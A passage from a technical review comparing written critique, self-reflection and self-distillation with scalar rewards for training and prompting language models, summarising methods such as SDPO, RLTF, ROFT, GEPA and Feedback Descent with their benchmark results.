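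The left-hand side is the information that Z gives about W to someone who already has X and M. A reflection based only on X and M adds no information about the world, however well the model writes it. If neither the record nor the model's knowledge bears on step 3, naming step 3 as the mistake is a guess, and it leaves the 99,999 remaining solutions exactly as likely as before. A critic that knows the answer can make the left-hand side positive, and so can a tool, such as a program run that shows an error the agent hadn't seen.

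You can't tell from a method's name whether its critique adds information. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* includes an agent whose reflections contain the correct answer, to measure how much a leaked answer would help. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls one of its conditions self-generated feedback, but the model can see the correct answer while writing it.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much each added level of detail in feedback helps a model fix an error. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert an error into good answers to 500 hard questions, for example by reversing a condition in some code, and write feedback on the error at three levels of detail. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised the answers, and a judge checked whether they had fixed the error.

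| Errors fixed (%) | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Told that there is a problem | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| Told what the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| Told how to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Elsewhere in the paper, the figures for Qwen3-8B are 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with full instructions. When told only that a problem existed, Gemini corrected about a quarter of the errors it had missed without feedback, and Qwen corrected about a fifth. When told how to fix the problem, Gemini corrected about two-thirds and Qwen about three-fifths. Gemini, the stronger model, had less to gain because it found most of the errors without feedback.

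Models don't use all the feedback they get. Jiang and colleagues gave five models up to ten attempts at each problem, with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, about 27 points more than when the feedback was only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the gain was about 11 points. Yet even the best models' final accuracy on AIME was 15% to 25% below what they could have reached by using all the good feedback.

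On some multiple-choice questions, models kept choosing one or two options after learning they were wrong. A learner in Xu and colleagues' theory would have eliminated them. Jiang and colleagues ruled out overconfidence and unfamiliar subject matter as the main causes, and found that different models got stuck on different questions. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones may be better at using feedback.

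### Reflection that extracts information

A reflection can still help if it draws attention to information the agent already has but failed to use, such as the lamp's location in the mug task.

Standard information theory doesn't measure this benefit because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message that contains a plan. An eavesdropper can't use the plan until someone decrypts the message. Decryption adds no information in the standard sense, but it creates what the paper calls usable information. Similarly, the question "what is 78,934 × 62,851?" determines its answer, but most people need to write out the steps to find it.

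*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to what a learner can store in its weights. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, started with only the rules and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. By the standard measures it had learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training algorithm are short and determine the rest. The paper's measure instead counts the patterns that a learner with limited computing power can extract. An agent that thinks longer about a failure may likewise find something it overlooked.

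Extraction works only when the model has the missing knowledge, because a model's feedback on its own work can't supply a fact it never learned, as Tayal and colleagues note. Models are also worse at judging fixes for errors they can't correct alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash pairs of revised answers in which only one had fixed the error. It preferred the right one 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. So self-critique is likely to be least reliable on the errors where the agent most needs help.

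Two further tests of pure extraction found small gains. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) added a self-critique stage to a method that revises answers to maths problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 58.0% on 500 problems and from 27.5% to 32.5% on a smaller set. *Double-Checker* (2025) asked two reasoning models to critique their own answers to the 2024 AIME. The 7-billion-parameter model never produced an informative critique, and its accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The 32-billion-parameter model produced one 8.5% of the time, and its accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

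### Replacing words with a number

In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared written and numerical feedback for learners that aren't language models. They trained small networks to control simulated vehicles and robots on eight tasks by copying expert demonstrations. They also had a larger set of demonstrations that included poor ones. A hand-written program labelled every action with a short text describing progress on the task, whether the action was good and how to move.

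A small language model learned to predict these labels from the situation and the action. The model then helped train the controller, which was penalized when its action made the expert's label less likely than the expert's action did. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues replaced the language model with a network that predicted a single reward. In another, the network predicted categories covering the same three topics as the text.

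The table shows success rates averaged over the eight tasks. The diffusion controller starts from a random action and refines it in several stages, while the simple controller outputs an action directly.

| Extra training signal | Simple controller (%) | Diffusion controller (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, expert actions only | 71.8 | 79.1 |
| Scalar reward | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| Categories | 74.2 | 79.3 |
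| Language | 79.2 | 82.6 |

Language did better than the scalar reward on average with both controllers. The largest gap was in closing a box, where the simple controller succeeded 80.4% of the time with language and 63.6% with the scalar reward. On the parking task, language and the scalar reward tied at 96.8%, and categories reached 100%.

This comparison of words with numbers is not entirely clean, because the language version used a pretrained model with 135 million parameters, while small networks trained from scratch predicted the rewards and categories. Yang and colleagues consider the categories to encode the same information as the text, yet categories beat the scalar reward by only about one point on average. Most of the advantage of language therefore seems to come from something other than extra information in the labels, and the pretrained model may account for some of it.

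The content of the labels mattered for the simple controller. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels between actions in the box task, its success rate fell from 80.4% to 55.6%, about the same as with no labels. Labels from OpenAI's o4-mini did no better, at 55.2%. They matched the program's assessment of whether an action was good only 46% of the time, and its movement advice 19% of the time. When a larger language model learned from the labels, however, the diffusion controller reached 71.2% with o4-mini's labels, slightly above the 69.2% it reached with the program's.

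## Does training on critique beat training on the success bit?

Three methods published in 2026 use text about a language model's attempts to update its weights. Each beat GRPO overall in its developers' tests, but each result has a weakness. SDPO fell behind GRPO in programming when other researchers tested it on problems outside its training set. RLTF made large gains, but its critiques came from a model with about thirty times as many parameters as the learner. ROFT needed much less computing time than GRPO, but it solved only six more tasks out of 500, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

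### How SDPO turns feedback into credit

In distillation, a student model learns to copy the predictions of a better model, the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), which instead uses the student itself as the teacher, with feedback added to its prompt.

First, the model makes several attempts at a problem. The program then collects feedback on each one, which can include error messages, failed tests and a correct solution from another attempt in the same group. With this feedback in the prompt, the model recomputes the probability of each token in its original attempt, without writing anything new. The advantage of a token ŷ at position t is the change in its log-probability:

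$$A_t(\hat y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here x is the problem, f is the feedback and y_{<t} is the attempt before token t. A token gets positive credit if the feedback makes it more likely.

In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the task is to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a range that ends at n + 1, which in Python includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model gave the "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 before the feedback and 0.1 after it. The advantage for the "+ 1" is then log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. Tokens in the function's name are about as likely as before, so their advantage is close to zero. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same penalty.

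SDPO also computes this advantage for the 100 most likely alternatives at each position, so it can raise the probability of a token that the model didn't write. If the model can infer the fix from the feedback, the training signal includes the correction as well as the position of the error.

The main test used 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts.

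The feedback in this experiment came from running the code and from the model's own correct programs, not from written critique. After up to 60 updates, Hübotter and colleagues measured accuracy of 39.9% with test output alone, 42.6% with correct programs alone and 48.3% with both. A success bit is enough to identify a correct program, so part of SDPO's gain came from making better use of that bit. Assigning credit more finely within an attempt also helped, but SDPO still beat GRPO when every token in an attempt got the same averaged advantage.

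### SDPO with only success bits

Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on science questions and on choosing the right call to a software tool, where the only feedback was whether each answer was correct. When an attempt failed, the teacher was given a successful attempt at the same question. If every attempt failed, there was no successful attempt to provide, so this version has the same problem with all-failure groups as GRPO.

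Average accuracy was 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO. The table shows SDPO's lead in percentage points after five hours of training.

| SDPO's lead over GRPO | Chemistry | Physics | Biology | Materials | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +6.4 | +2.9 | −3.1 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Olmo3-7B | +23.3 | +2.8 | −3.0 | +4.1 | −2.9 |

GRPO won in biology with both models and in tool use with Olmo3. Most of SDPO's average lead came from Olmo3 in chemistry, and without that result the lead is about one point. GRPO was a strong baseline because it included several recent improvements and its settings were tuned separately. But each score is the best a method reached within the five hours, so the scores don't show any later decline.

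SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. One printed question is about how a molecule divides between oil-like and watery liquids, with four numbers to choose from. The GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait", and chose wrongly. The SDPO model wrote 764 tokens and chose correctly, but its method was closer to an educated guess than to a calculation. It picked the only option between 2 and 3, which it gave as the typical range.

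### Does the gain carry over to new problems?

For the LiveCodeBench result, SDPO trained on all 131 problems with half of each problem's tests hidden, and the final evaluation used the same problems with all their tests, so it did not measure performance on new problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, instead trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. They ran each method four times, with 200 updates per run.

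| Change in accuracy on unseen problems (points) | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

On the training problems, they reproduced SDPO's lead at 80 updates, where the original comparison stopped, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 updates with both Qwen models. SDPO kept most of its gain when the training problems came with new tests, so it had learned to solve those problems, not just to pass particular tests. The skill didn't carry over to other problems. Qwen3-14B also wrote fewer distinct programs for each training problem after SDPO than after GRPO.

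Adhinarta and colleagues found a similar pattern in science. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B scored 77.7% in chemistry with SDPO and 68.9% with GRPO. But its average score on biology, materials, physics and tool use fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with GRPO. SDPO lowered performance outside the training subject in four of five cases. The exception was training on tool use, which lowered the model's score on tool use itself from 57.9% to 53.5%.

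Hübotter and colleagues found no such damage when they trained a model on programming and then tested its general knowledge and instruction following. It averaged 42.4%, slightly above the 41.8% for GRPO and slightly below the 43.5% the model scored before training. How much a model loses therefore seems to depend on what it trains on and which other skills the tests cover.

The largest model in these comparisons has 14 billion parameters. Hübotter and colleagues argue that SDPO should suit stronger models, which are better at learning from text in the prompt. In their tests, SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But those tests measured accuracy on the training problems. On new problems, the 14-billion-parameter model still did better with GRPO.

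### Why a teacher that knows the answer can mislead

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, attribute the degradation to the loss of expressed doubt. A model that has seen the solution has no need to write "wait" or "maybe". A student model that copies it learns to sound equally sure, even though it has to solve the problem without seeing the solution.

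They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 maths problems that it usually failed and varied how much help it saw.

| Help in the prompt | Correct (%) | Average length (tokens) | Expressions of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer the model wrote after seeing the solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
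| Full solution with reasoning | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then trained the model on 800 correct answers. Training on answers the model had written without help lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on answers it had written with the full solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. Every answer in both sets was correct, so a success bit could not have been used to identify the set that lowered the score more.

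SDPO did similar damage when the teacher saw full solutions. The model's AIME score fell by about 40% of its original value, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Hiding the solution's reasoning from the teacher reduced the harm. Kim and colleagues suggest that short, confident answers work well when training covers only a few kinds of problem, which may explain SDPO's success in chemistry. Unfamiliar problems require more checking and backtracking.

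Other tests in 2026 also went badly. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO drove an 8-billion-parameter base model's maths score to zero within 20 steps. *CEPO* (2026) found that SDPO and a similar method, OPSD, lowered models' scores on four of five benchmarks. OPSD's teacher sees a reference solution but no error messages. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of training on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found that it helped only under narrow conditions.

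*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, concludes that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, so a complete worked solution is more dangerous than an error message. The evidence that students copy what only the teacher knew is mixed. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trained agents on TauBench, a test of customer-service tasks, and found that they did not reveal such information more often during evaluation as training progressed. This does not rule out Kim and colleagues' explanation, because a student can pick up the teacher's confidence without repeating its facts.

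The reference solution may also have less influence than its place in the prompt suggests. Adhinarta and colleagues found that adding the solution in OPSD barely changed the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the student's tokens. Most of OPSD's benefit came from using Qwen's "thinking" mode for the teacher but not the student. This is compatible with the table above, because a model that writes a fresh answer can follow the solution from the first word, whereas a teacher that rescores an attempt has to continue from whatever the student wrote.

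### A better teacher can still lower the student's reward

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that SDPO's objective can make a student worse even if its teacher is better on average.

| Probability (%) | Excellent (1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 45 | 1 | 54 | 0.455 |
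| Student before training | 10 | 60 | 30 | 0.400 |
| After a small SDPO-style step | 14 | 48 | 38 | 0.379 |
| After a small step with their method | 13.5 | 54.1 | 32.4 | 0.406 |

The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so the SDPO-style step moves probability away from it quickly. Much of that probability goes to the bad answer. The student would still end up better off if it trained until it matched this teacher. But in SDPO the teacher changes as the student does, so the student may never reach that point.

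Agrawal and colleagues propose DistIL, which trains the student to give the teacher's answers a high probability. To a first approximation, a small training step mixes a little of the teacher's behaviour into the student's, so the average reward rises if the teacher is better. They report that DistIL beat GRPO, SDPO and OPSD in science, programming and hard maths. The proof of improvement depends on having a better teacher and covers only reward on the training problems, so it doesn't rule out overfitting.

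*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) is more cautious. The verdict determines whether an attempt's tokens become more or less likely, and the teacher affects only the size of the change. If the teacher gives a token probability P_T and the student gives it P_S, the method multiplies the token's GRPO advantage by P_T/P_S in a successful attempt and by P_S/P_T in a failed one, within limits. For example, if a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25 and the teacher considers one of its tokens half as likely as the student does, that token's penalty can grow to −0.5. A misleading teacher can therefore distort the credit each token gets but cannot reverse the verdict. The drawback is that the student again learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

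### SDPO as a search for one hard solution

Poor transfer to new problems matters less when the aim is to solve one particular problem. Hübotter and colleagues also ran SDPO on single LiveCodeBench questions, updating the weights after each batch of 16 attempts. They compared it with independent attempts and with a conversation that kept past feedback in the prompt.

Nine questions were so hard that the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of solving them in 64 attempts. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for the conversation. It needed about a third as many attempts to reach a 22% chance of success. On 19 easier questions, SDPO succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 72.3% for independent attempts and 68.4% for the conversation.

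With nine questions, a lead of about 12 points over independent attempts is roughly one question. SDPO solved one question that the other methods did not, after 321 attempts. The conversation was also at a disadvantage, because its prompt filled up after about 1,000 attempts and the program began to discard old feedback.

These results still show an advantage of text over a success bit, because the model could learn from text before its first success, when GRPO would have had nothing to learn from. The feedback was too weak to give the answer away, since on 78% of the questions the initial teacher never succeeded even with feedback in its prompt. Repeated small corrections eventually produced solutions that reading the feedback once did not.

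### RLTF and the first answer

A user usually wants a good first answer and won't supply a critique. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model with critiques, then measured how well it answered with none in the prompt. They call this problem reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF).

The obvious way to train on critique is to have the model answer, read a critique and answer again, then use GRPO to reward both answers. This taught the model to use critiques but usually did little for its first answer. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, it brought accuracy to 63.6% on the second answer but only 35.2% on the first, compared with 37.3% for ordinary GRPO, which trained on single answers. The first answer gained little because the second answer's reward mainly teaches the model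 what to write when a critique is in the prompt, and the model writes its first answer without one.

The first remedy, RLTF-SD, trains the model to produce the revised answer from the original question alone. Each revised answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If one of eight first answers is right, and all eight are right after the critiques, each revision has an advantage of 0.875. If the baseline were the average reward of the revisions instead, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the corrections.

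Strictly, the program should also correct for the revisions having come from a prompt that contained a critique. Song, Chen and colleagues left this correction out. On AIME problems, the logarithm of the correction factor averaged about 142 per answer, which would have made the updates very unstable. Omitting the correction introduced some bias, but accuracy was higher.

The second remedy, RLTF-FM, trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside the usual rewards, so even a failed attempt gives it a full paragraph of critique to learn from. The trained model can also critique its own answers at inference time, although the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

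The table shows the accuracy of first answers. The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, and the training problems for the two maths tests came from DAPO, a collection of competition questions.

| First answers correct (%) | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, two answers | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path through a grid | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
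| Binary matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The binary matrix puzzle, where the task is to find how far each cell in a grid is from the nearest zero, is an exception to the usual pattern. On this puzzle, ordinary training on two answers was enough to teach the first answer too. In maths, the gains over GRPO were only two to four points.

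### Who wrote the critique?

RLTF's critiques came from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the learner had 8 billion parameters. The printed instructions to the critic contain no reference answer, so the critic had to solve the problems itself. The instructions call for concrete hints and don't forbid revealing the answer.

In two of the printed examples, the critique included a correct answer. In a grid puzzle, the learner had said that no path existed, and the critique listed every square on a correct path. In a maths problem, the learner used the right method but got the final addition wrong, and the critique stated the correct total. Such feedback is close to a demonstration, which is the most informative kind of feedback in Xu and colleagues' theory.

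Song, Chen and colleagues tested whether the critique's content mattered. When they replaced it with one sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct, RLTF-SD did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. This is good evidence that a model can learn more from an informed critique than from a success bit. But they didn't compare this method with training on the strong model's own solutions, so the result doesn't show that critique is the better way to use a strong model. It also leaves open what happens when no stronger model exists, which is the situation developers of the most capable models face.

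Two methods from 2025 use critiques in other ways. Luo and colleagues, who argued that a single score doesn't show what is wrong with a response, train a feedback-conditional policy, which learns to produce each response when given the feedback that response received. When the model is used, the prompt includes positive feedback, and the model writes a response to match. Hübotter and colleagues point out that this method does not identify which part of a failed response went wrong. Critique-GRPO has the model revise its answers after a critique and learns from both the original answers and the revisions. Like RLTF-SD, it depends on critiques that lead to better answers.

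### ROFT trains only on explanations

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, removed both the stronger critic and the direct training on answers. In their method, ROFT (Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning), an agent attempts a software task and then writes four short explanations of what happened. ROFT trains the model to predict those explanations from the task and the attempt. It never directly rewards or penalises the actions, and the agent doesn't see its old explanations during later tasks.

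In one published example of a failure, a function's internal setting had the same name as a field in the user's database. The agent renamed the setting in one function but missed the same clash in another. In its explanation, the agent identified the incomplete fix and advised checking related functions when such names can clash. Learning to write this explanation can help the agent only by changing the weights that also choose its actions.

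Light and colleagues compared ROFT with GRPO and four other methods on SWE-bench Verified. The agent, Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 767 software tasks.

| Method | What the model learns to produce | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 44.2 |
| ERL | Reflections that led to success, and the successful retries | 45.6 |
| CFT | Critiques written by GPT-6 Luna | 46.0 |
| SCFT | Its own critiques together with successful revisions | 46.8 |
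| SSD | All its own attempts, whether they succeeded or not | 47.0 |
| GRPO | Attempts with above-average rewards | 48.0 |
| ROFT | Its own explanations | 49.2 |

ROFT solved 246 tasks and GRPO solved 240, too small a difference to show that ROFT is better. SSD uses no feedback, yet its 2.8-point gain is more than half of ROFT's 5-point gain. Critiques from a much stronger model helped less than the agent's own explanations, though RLTF's results might suggest otherwise. Light and colleagues suspect that a model learns more easily from its own text.

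ROFT's clearer advantage is speed. It reached 49.0% after 1.3 hours, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0% on the same hardware. Further training did not help either method. ROFT's success on its training tasks began to decline after about 18 updates, and GRPO's score on SWE-bench Verified fell to 46.0% by update 90. With a 9-billion-parameter model, ROFT scored 58.8% and GRPO scored 55.8% after 20 updates each, when GRPO was only halfway through its planned training.

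ROFT beat GRPO on SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder software tasks, but the paper reports two different scores for ROFT. The abstract gives 26.8%, which would be 196 of 731 tasks, and the main text gives 29.0%, or 212 tasks. The paper doesn't explain the difference. GRPO solved 185 tasks, so ROFT's lead is either 11 tasks or 27.

### Did ROFT work without a verifier?

The abstract also says that ROFT achieved these scores without a verifier, but in the main run the agent saw the final verdict and the output of the hidden tests before it wrote each explanation. The verdicts were not used as rewards, but the agent knew from them what to explain. Light and colleagues had also used verdicts to choose the training tasks, keeping only those on which the untrained model succeeded at least once and failed at least once in three attempts.

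In a separate run, the agent also solved 246 tasks without seeing the final verdict or test output, though it could still see the results of any tests it ran itself. ROFT therefore doesn't seem to need the final verdict on tasks chosen in this way, but that conclusion rests on one run.

Light and colleagues also trained the agent on single tasks that it had failed in all 64 initial attempts. After 40 updates, it succeeded in 1.75% of attempts on one task and 3.29% on another. They present this as learning beyond the model's original reach, but the initial failures don't show that the tasks were out of reach. An agent with a steady 1.75% success rate has a 32% chance of failing 64 times in a row, and at 3.29% the chance is 12%. The agent's improvement on a task it had initially solved twice in 64 attempts is better evidence that it learned something. Its success rate on that task rose from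 about 3% to 12% after 40 updates, although GRPO could also have learned from the two early successes.

### Can explanations assign credit to actions?

To find out which actions ROFT encouraged, Light and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label each turn in 254 recorded attempts as correct, incorrect, mixed or uncertain. They then checked which turns had become more likely after ten updates.

| Turns that became more likely (%) | Correct turns | Incorrect turns |
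|---|---|---|
| ROFT | 32.4 | 21.2 |
| GRPO | 44.1 | 45.3 |

GRPO made correct and incorrect turns more likely at about the same rate, as expected from a method that gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. ROFT made correct turns more likely at a higher rate than incorrect ones, though its training target did not label which turns were correct. It was still far from precise, since most correct turns did not become more likely. A single model, which could see the final verdict, judged which turns were correct, and nobody audited its labels.

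The content of the explanations also affected how the agent worked. In another run, the agent had to explain after each success how it could have finished the task more directly. Around the tenth update, its attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens and 13.1% fewer turns than under the standard instructions, even though it was not rewarded for brevity. It also succeeded slightly less often on its training tasks (58.4% of attempts, compared with 61.6%).

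## Can critique improve prompts and programs while the model stays fixed?

SDPO, RLTF and ROFT use text to change a model's weights. With the weights fixed, critique can instead guide edits to a computer program, the written formula of a molecule, or a prompt that the model reads before every task of a certain kind. Reflexion also leaves the weights unchanged, but its notes cover only one task.

### How GEPA edits a prompt

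Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a short prompt and repeat these steps until they run out of attempts:

1. The program picks a prompt from a pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
2. The model attempts three training tasks with that prompt. The program records its reasoning, its actions, its scores and any text from the scorer, such as error messages.
3. A language model reads the record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
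4. The model repeats the three tasks with the new prompt. If the average score hasn't risen, the program discards the new prompt.
5. Otherwise, the program adds the new prompt to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set, which has 300 tasks in several of the experiments.

At the end, the program returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

One of the systems GEPA improved answers HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia more than once. The starting prompt for the second search was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version adds that the first search usually covers one part of the question and the second should look for what is missing. If the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the suggested query is "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

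The rule for picking a prompt in step 1 keeps the pool varied. Suppose prompt A solves validation tasks 1 and 2, B solves only task 3, and C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every task, and then picks A twice as often as B. A program that always edited the best prompt would never edit B, the only prompt that solves task 3. On four benchmarks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best prompt.

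### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six benchmarks, using Qwen3-8B. One of the benchmarks, HoVer, tests whether a system can find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether it follows exact instructions about the form of an answer, and PUPA tests whether it can get help from an outside model without leaking personal details. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each benchmark.

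| Score (%) | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored clearly higher on the two search benchmarks and lower on AIME. It used most of its attempts to score prompts on the validation set, and needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to reach its best prompts.

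GEPA also had more information than GRPO. On HotpotQA and HoVer, its feedback listed the correct documents that the system had not yet found, while GRPO got only a score. This list may have contributed as much to the large gains there as the use of language did. GRPO's run of 24,000 attempts was also short. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues note that other researchers use up to hundreds of thousands. GRPO trained only a small add-on to the model's weights, but training all the weights in a check on HoVer gave a similar gap between the two methods.

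The same loop can improve programs. GPT-4o wrote low-level code for an AMD chip and revised it up to ten times after reading error messages. Its programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, and GEPA raised this to 30.52%. Here the aim was to solve the given tasks, so GEPA trained and tested on the same ones. Its feedback included passages from technical manuals, chosen to match the errors. A single prompt from this process reached 26.85% without access to the manuals, while the original agent reached 16.33% with access.

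### Feedback Descent collects reasons for a preference

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) revises a text through repeated comparisons. A language model edits the best version so far, then an evaluator picks the better of the two versions and gives reasons. The model edits the winner next. The program saves the reasons whichever version wins, and the model reads all of them before each new edit. For code that draws a unicorn, one reason might be that the legs should connect to the body.

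Their main test was to design molecules that bind to a given protein and would make plausible drugs. A molecule's score is

$$s = -V - 10(1-Q),$$

where V is the binding energy that a simulator predicts (lower is better) and Q is a measure of drug-likeness from 0 to 1. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* compares two molecules for one protein. Metoprolol, a widely prescribed drug, has V = −7.1 and Q = 0.714, so it scores 4.24. The other molecule has V = −6.8 and Q = 0.824, so it scores 5.04. The scores don't show that the second molecule binds more weakly, or that it lacks a chemical group that helps metoprolol hold on to the protein. A chemist who knew this could keep the second molecule's frame and add the group.

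| Method | Average score on six proteins |
|---|---|
| REINVENT, reinforcement learning | 8.90 |
| GP-BO, the best specialised method | 9.46 |
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| Told only whether the newest molecule is better | 8.17 |
| No feedback, many independent proposals | 8.13 |
| Feedback shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

Feedback Descent beat REINVENT on all six proteins and needed 3.8 times fewer simulations on average. For three of the proteins, it also found a molecule better than any in a database of about 260,000.

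On average, the model did about as well with no feedback as with a yes-or-no verdict. But the experiment doesn't show that written critique is better than numerical scores. REINVENT learned from numerical scores and did better than the language model with verdicts alone, and Lee and colleagues didn't test a language model that saw only the scores. Much of the "critique" was chemical measurements and data on similar known compounds, which would have been new information to the model in any form.

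Lee and colleagues also used Feedback Descent to improve prompts. The program finds tasks on which one prompt succeeds and the other fails, and a model proposes explanations for the difference. A statistical test then removes explanations that don't fit the pattern of successes and failures, so the remaining critiques are based on many binary results. With Qwen3-8B, Feedback Descent scored 60.0% on HotpotQA, 60.0% on HoVer, 38.8% on IFBench and 90.9% on PUPA. It beat GRPO on all four, but the GRPO scores came from the GEPA experiments, so this is not a second independent test of reinforcement learning. Feedback Descent beat GEPA by 8 points on HoVer, and their scores on the other three benchmarks were close.

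### Critique proposes and the score selects

Both methods use critique to propose changes and a score or preference to choose which ones to keep. If GEPA's reflection model gives a convincing but wrong diagnosis, the new prompt will usually fail to raise the score, and GEPA will discard it. The score also determines what the search optimizes for. When Agrawal, Tan and colleagues rewarded failure and asked for distracting trivia, GEPA found a prompt with facts about honey and the Nile that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%.

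Selecting the best of several prompts can help a lot, even without critique. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) showed a model a few random training examples, but no record of failures, had it write new prompts, and kept whichever prompt scored best on validation tasks. The table shows results with GPT-4.1 mini.

| Score (%) | Starting prompt | GEPA | Selection without critique |
|---|---|---|---|
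| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

GEPA's average gain of 10.9 points is close to the 12.2 that its developers reported for the same model, so the original result holds up. But the simpler method matched GEPA with 55% fewer attempts. These are single runs, and Chen gave the simpler method as many attempts as GEPA on HoVer after a smaller run had done badly. On HotpotQA, six times as many attempts brought the simpler method to 63.7%, still slightly behind GEPA. Critique therefore seems to help on some tasks, but it isn't obvious which ones. GEPA's feedback named the missing documents on both HotpotQA and HoVer, but GEPA beat the simpler method only on HotpotQA.

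### When the score selects a lucky prompt

If a program tests many prompts on the same small validation set, the winner may just have been lucky. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate the gain that luck alone would produce as

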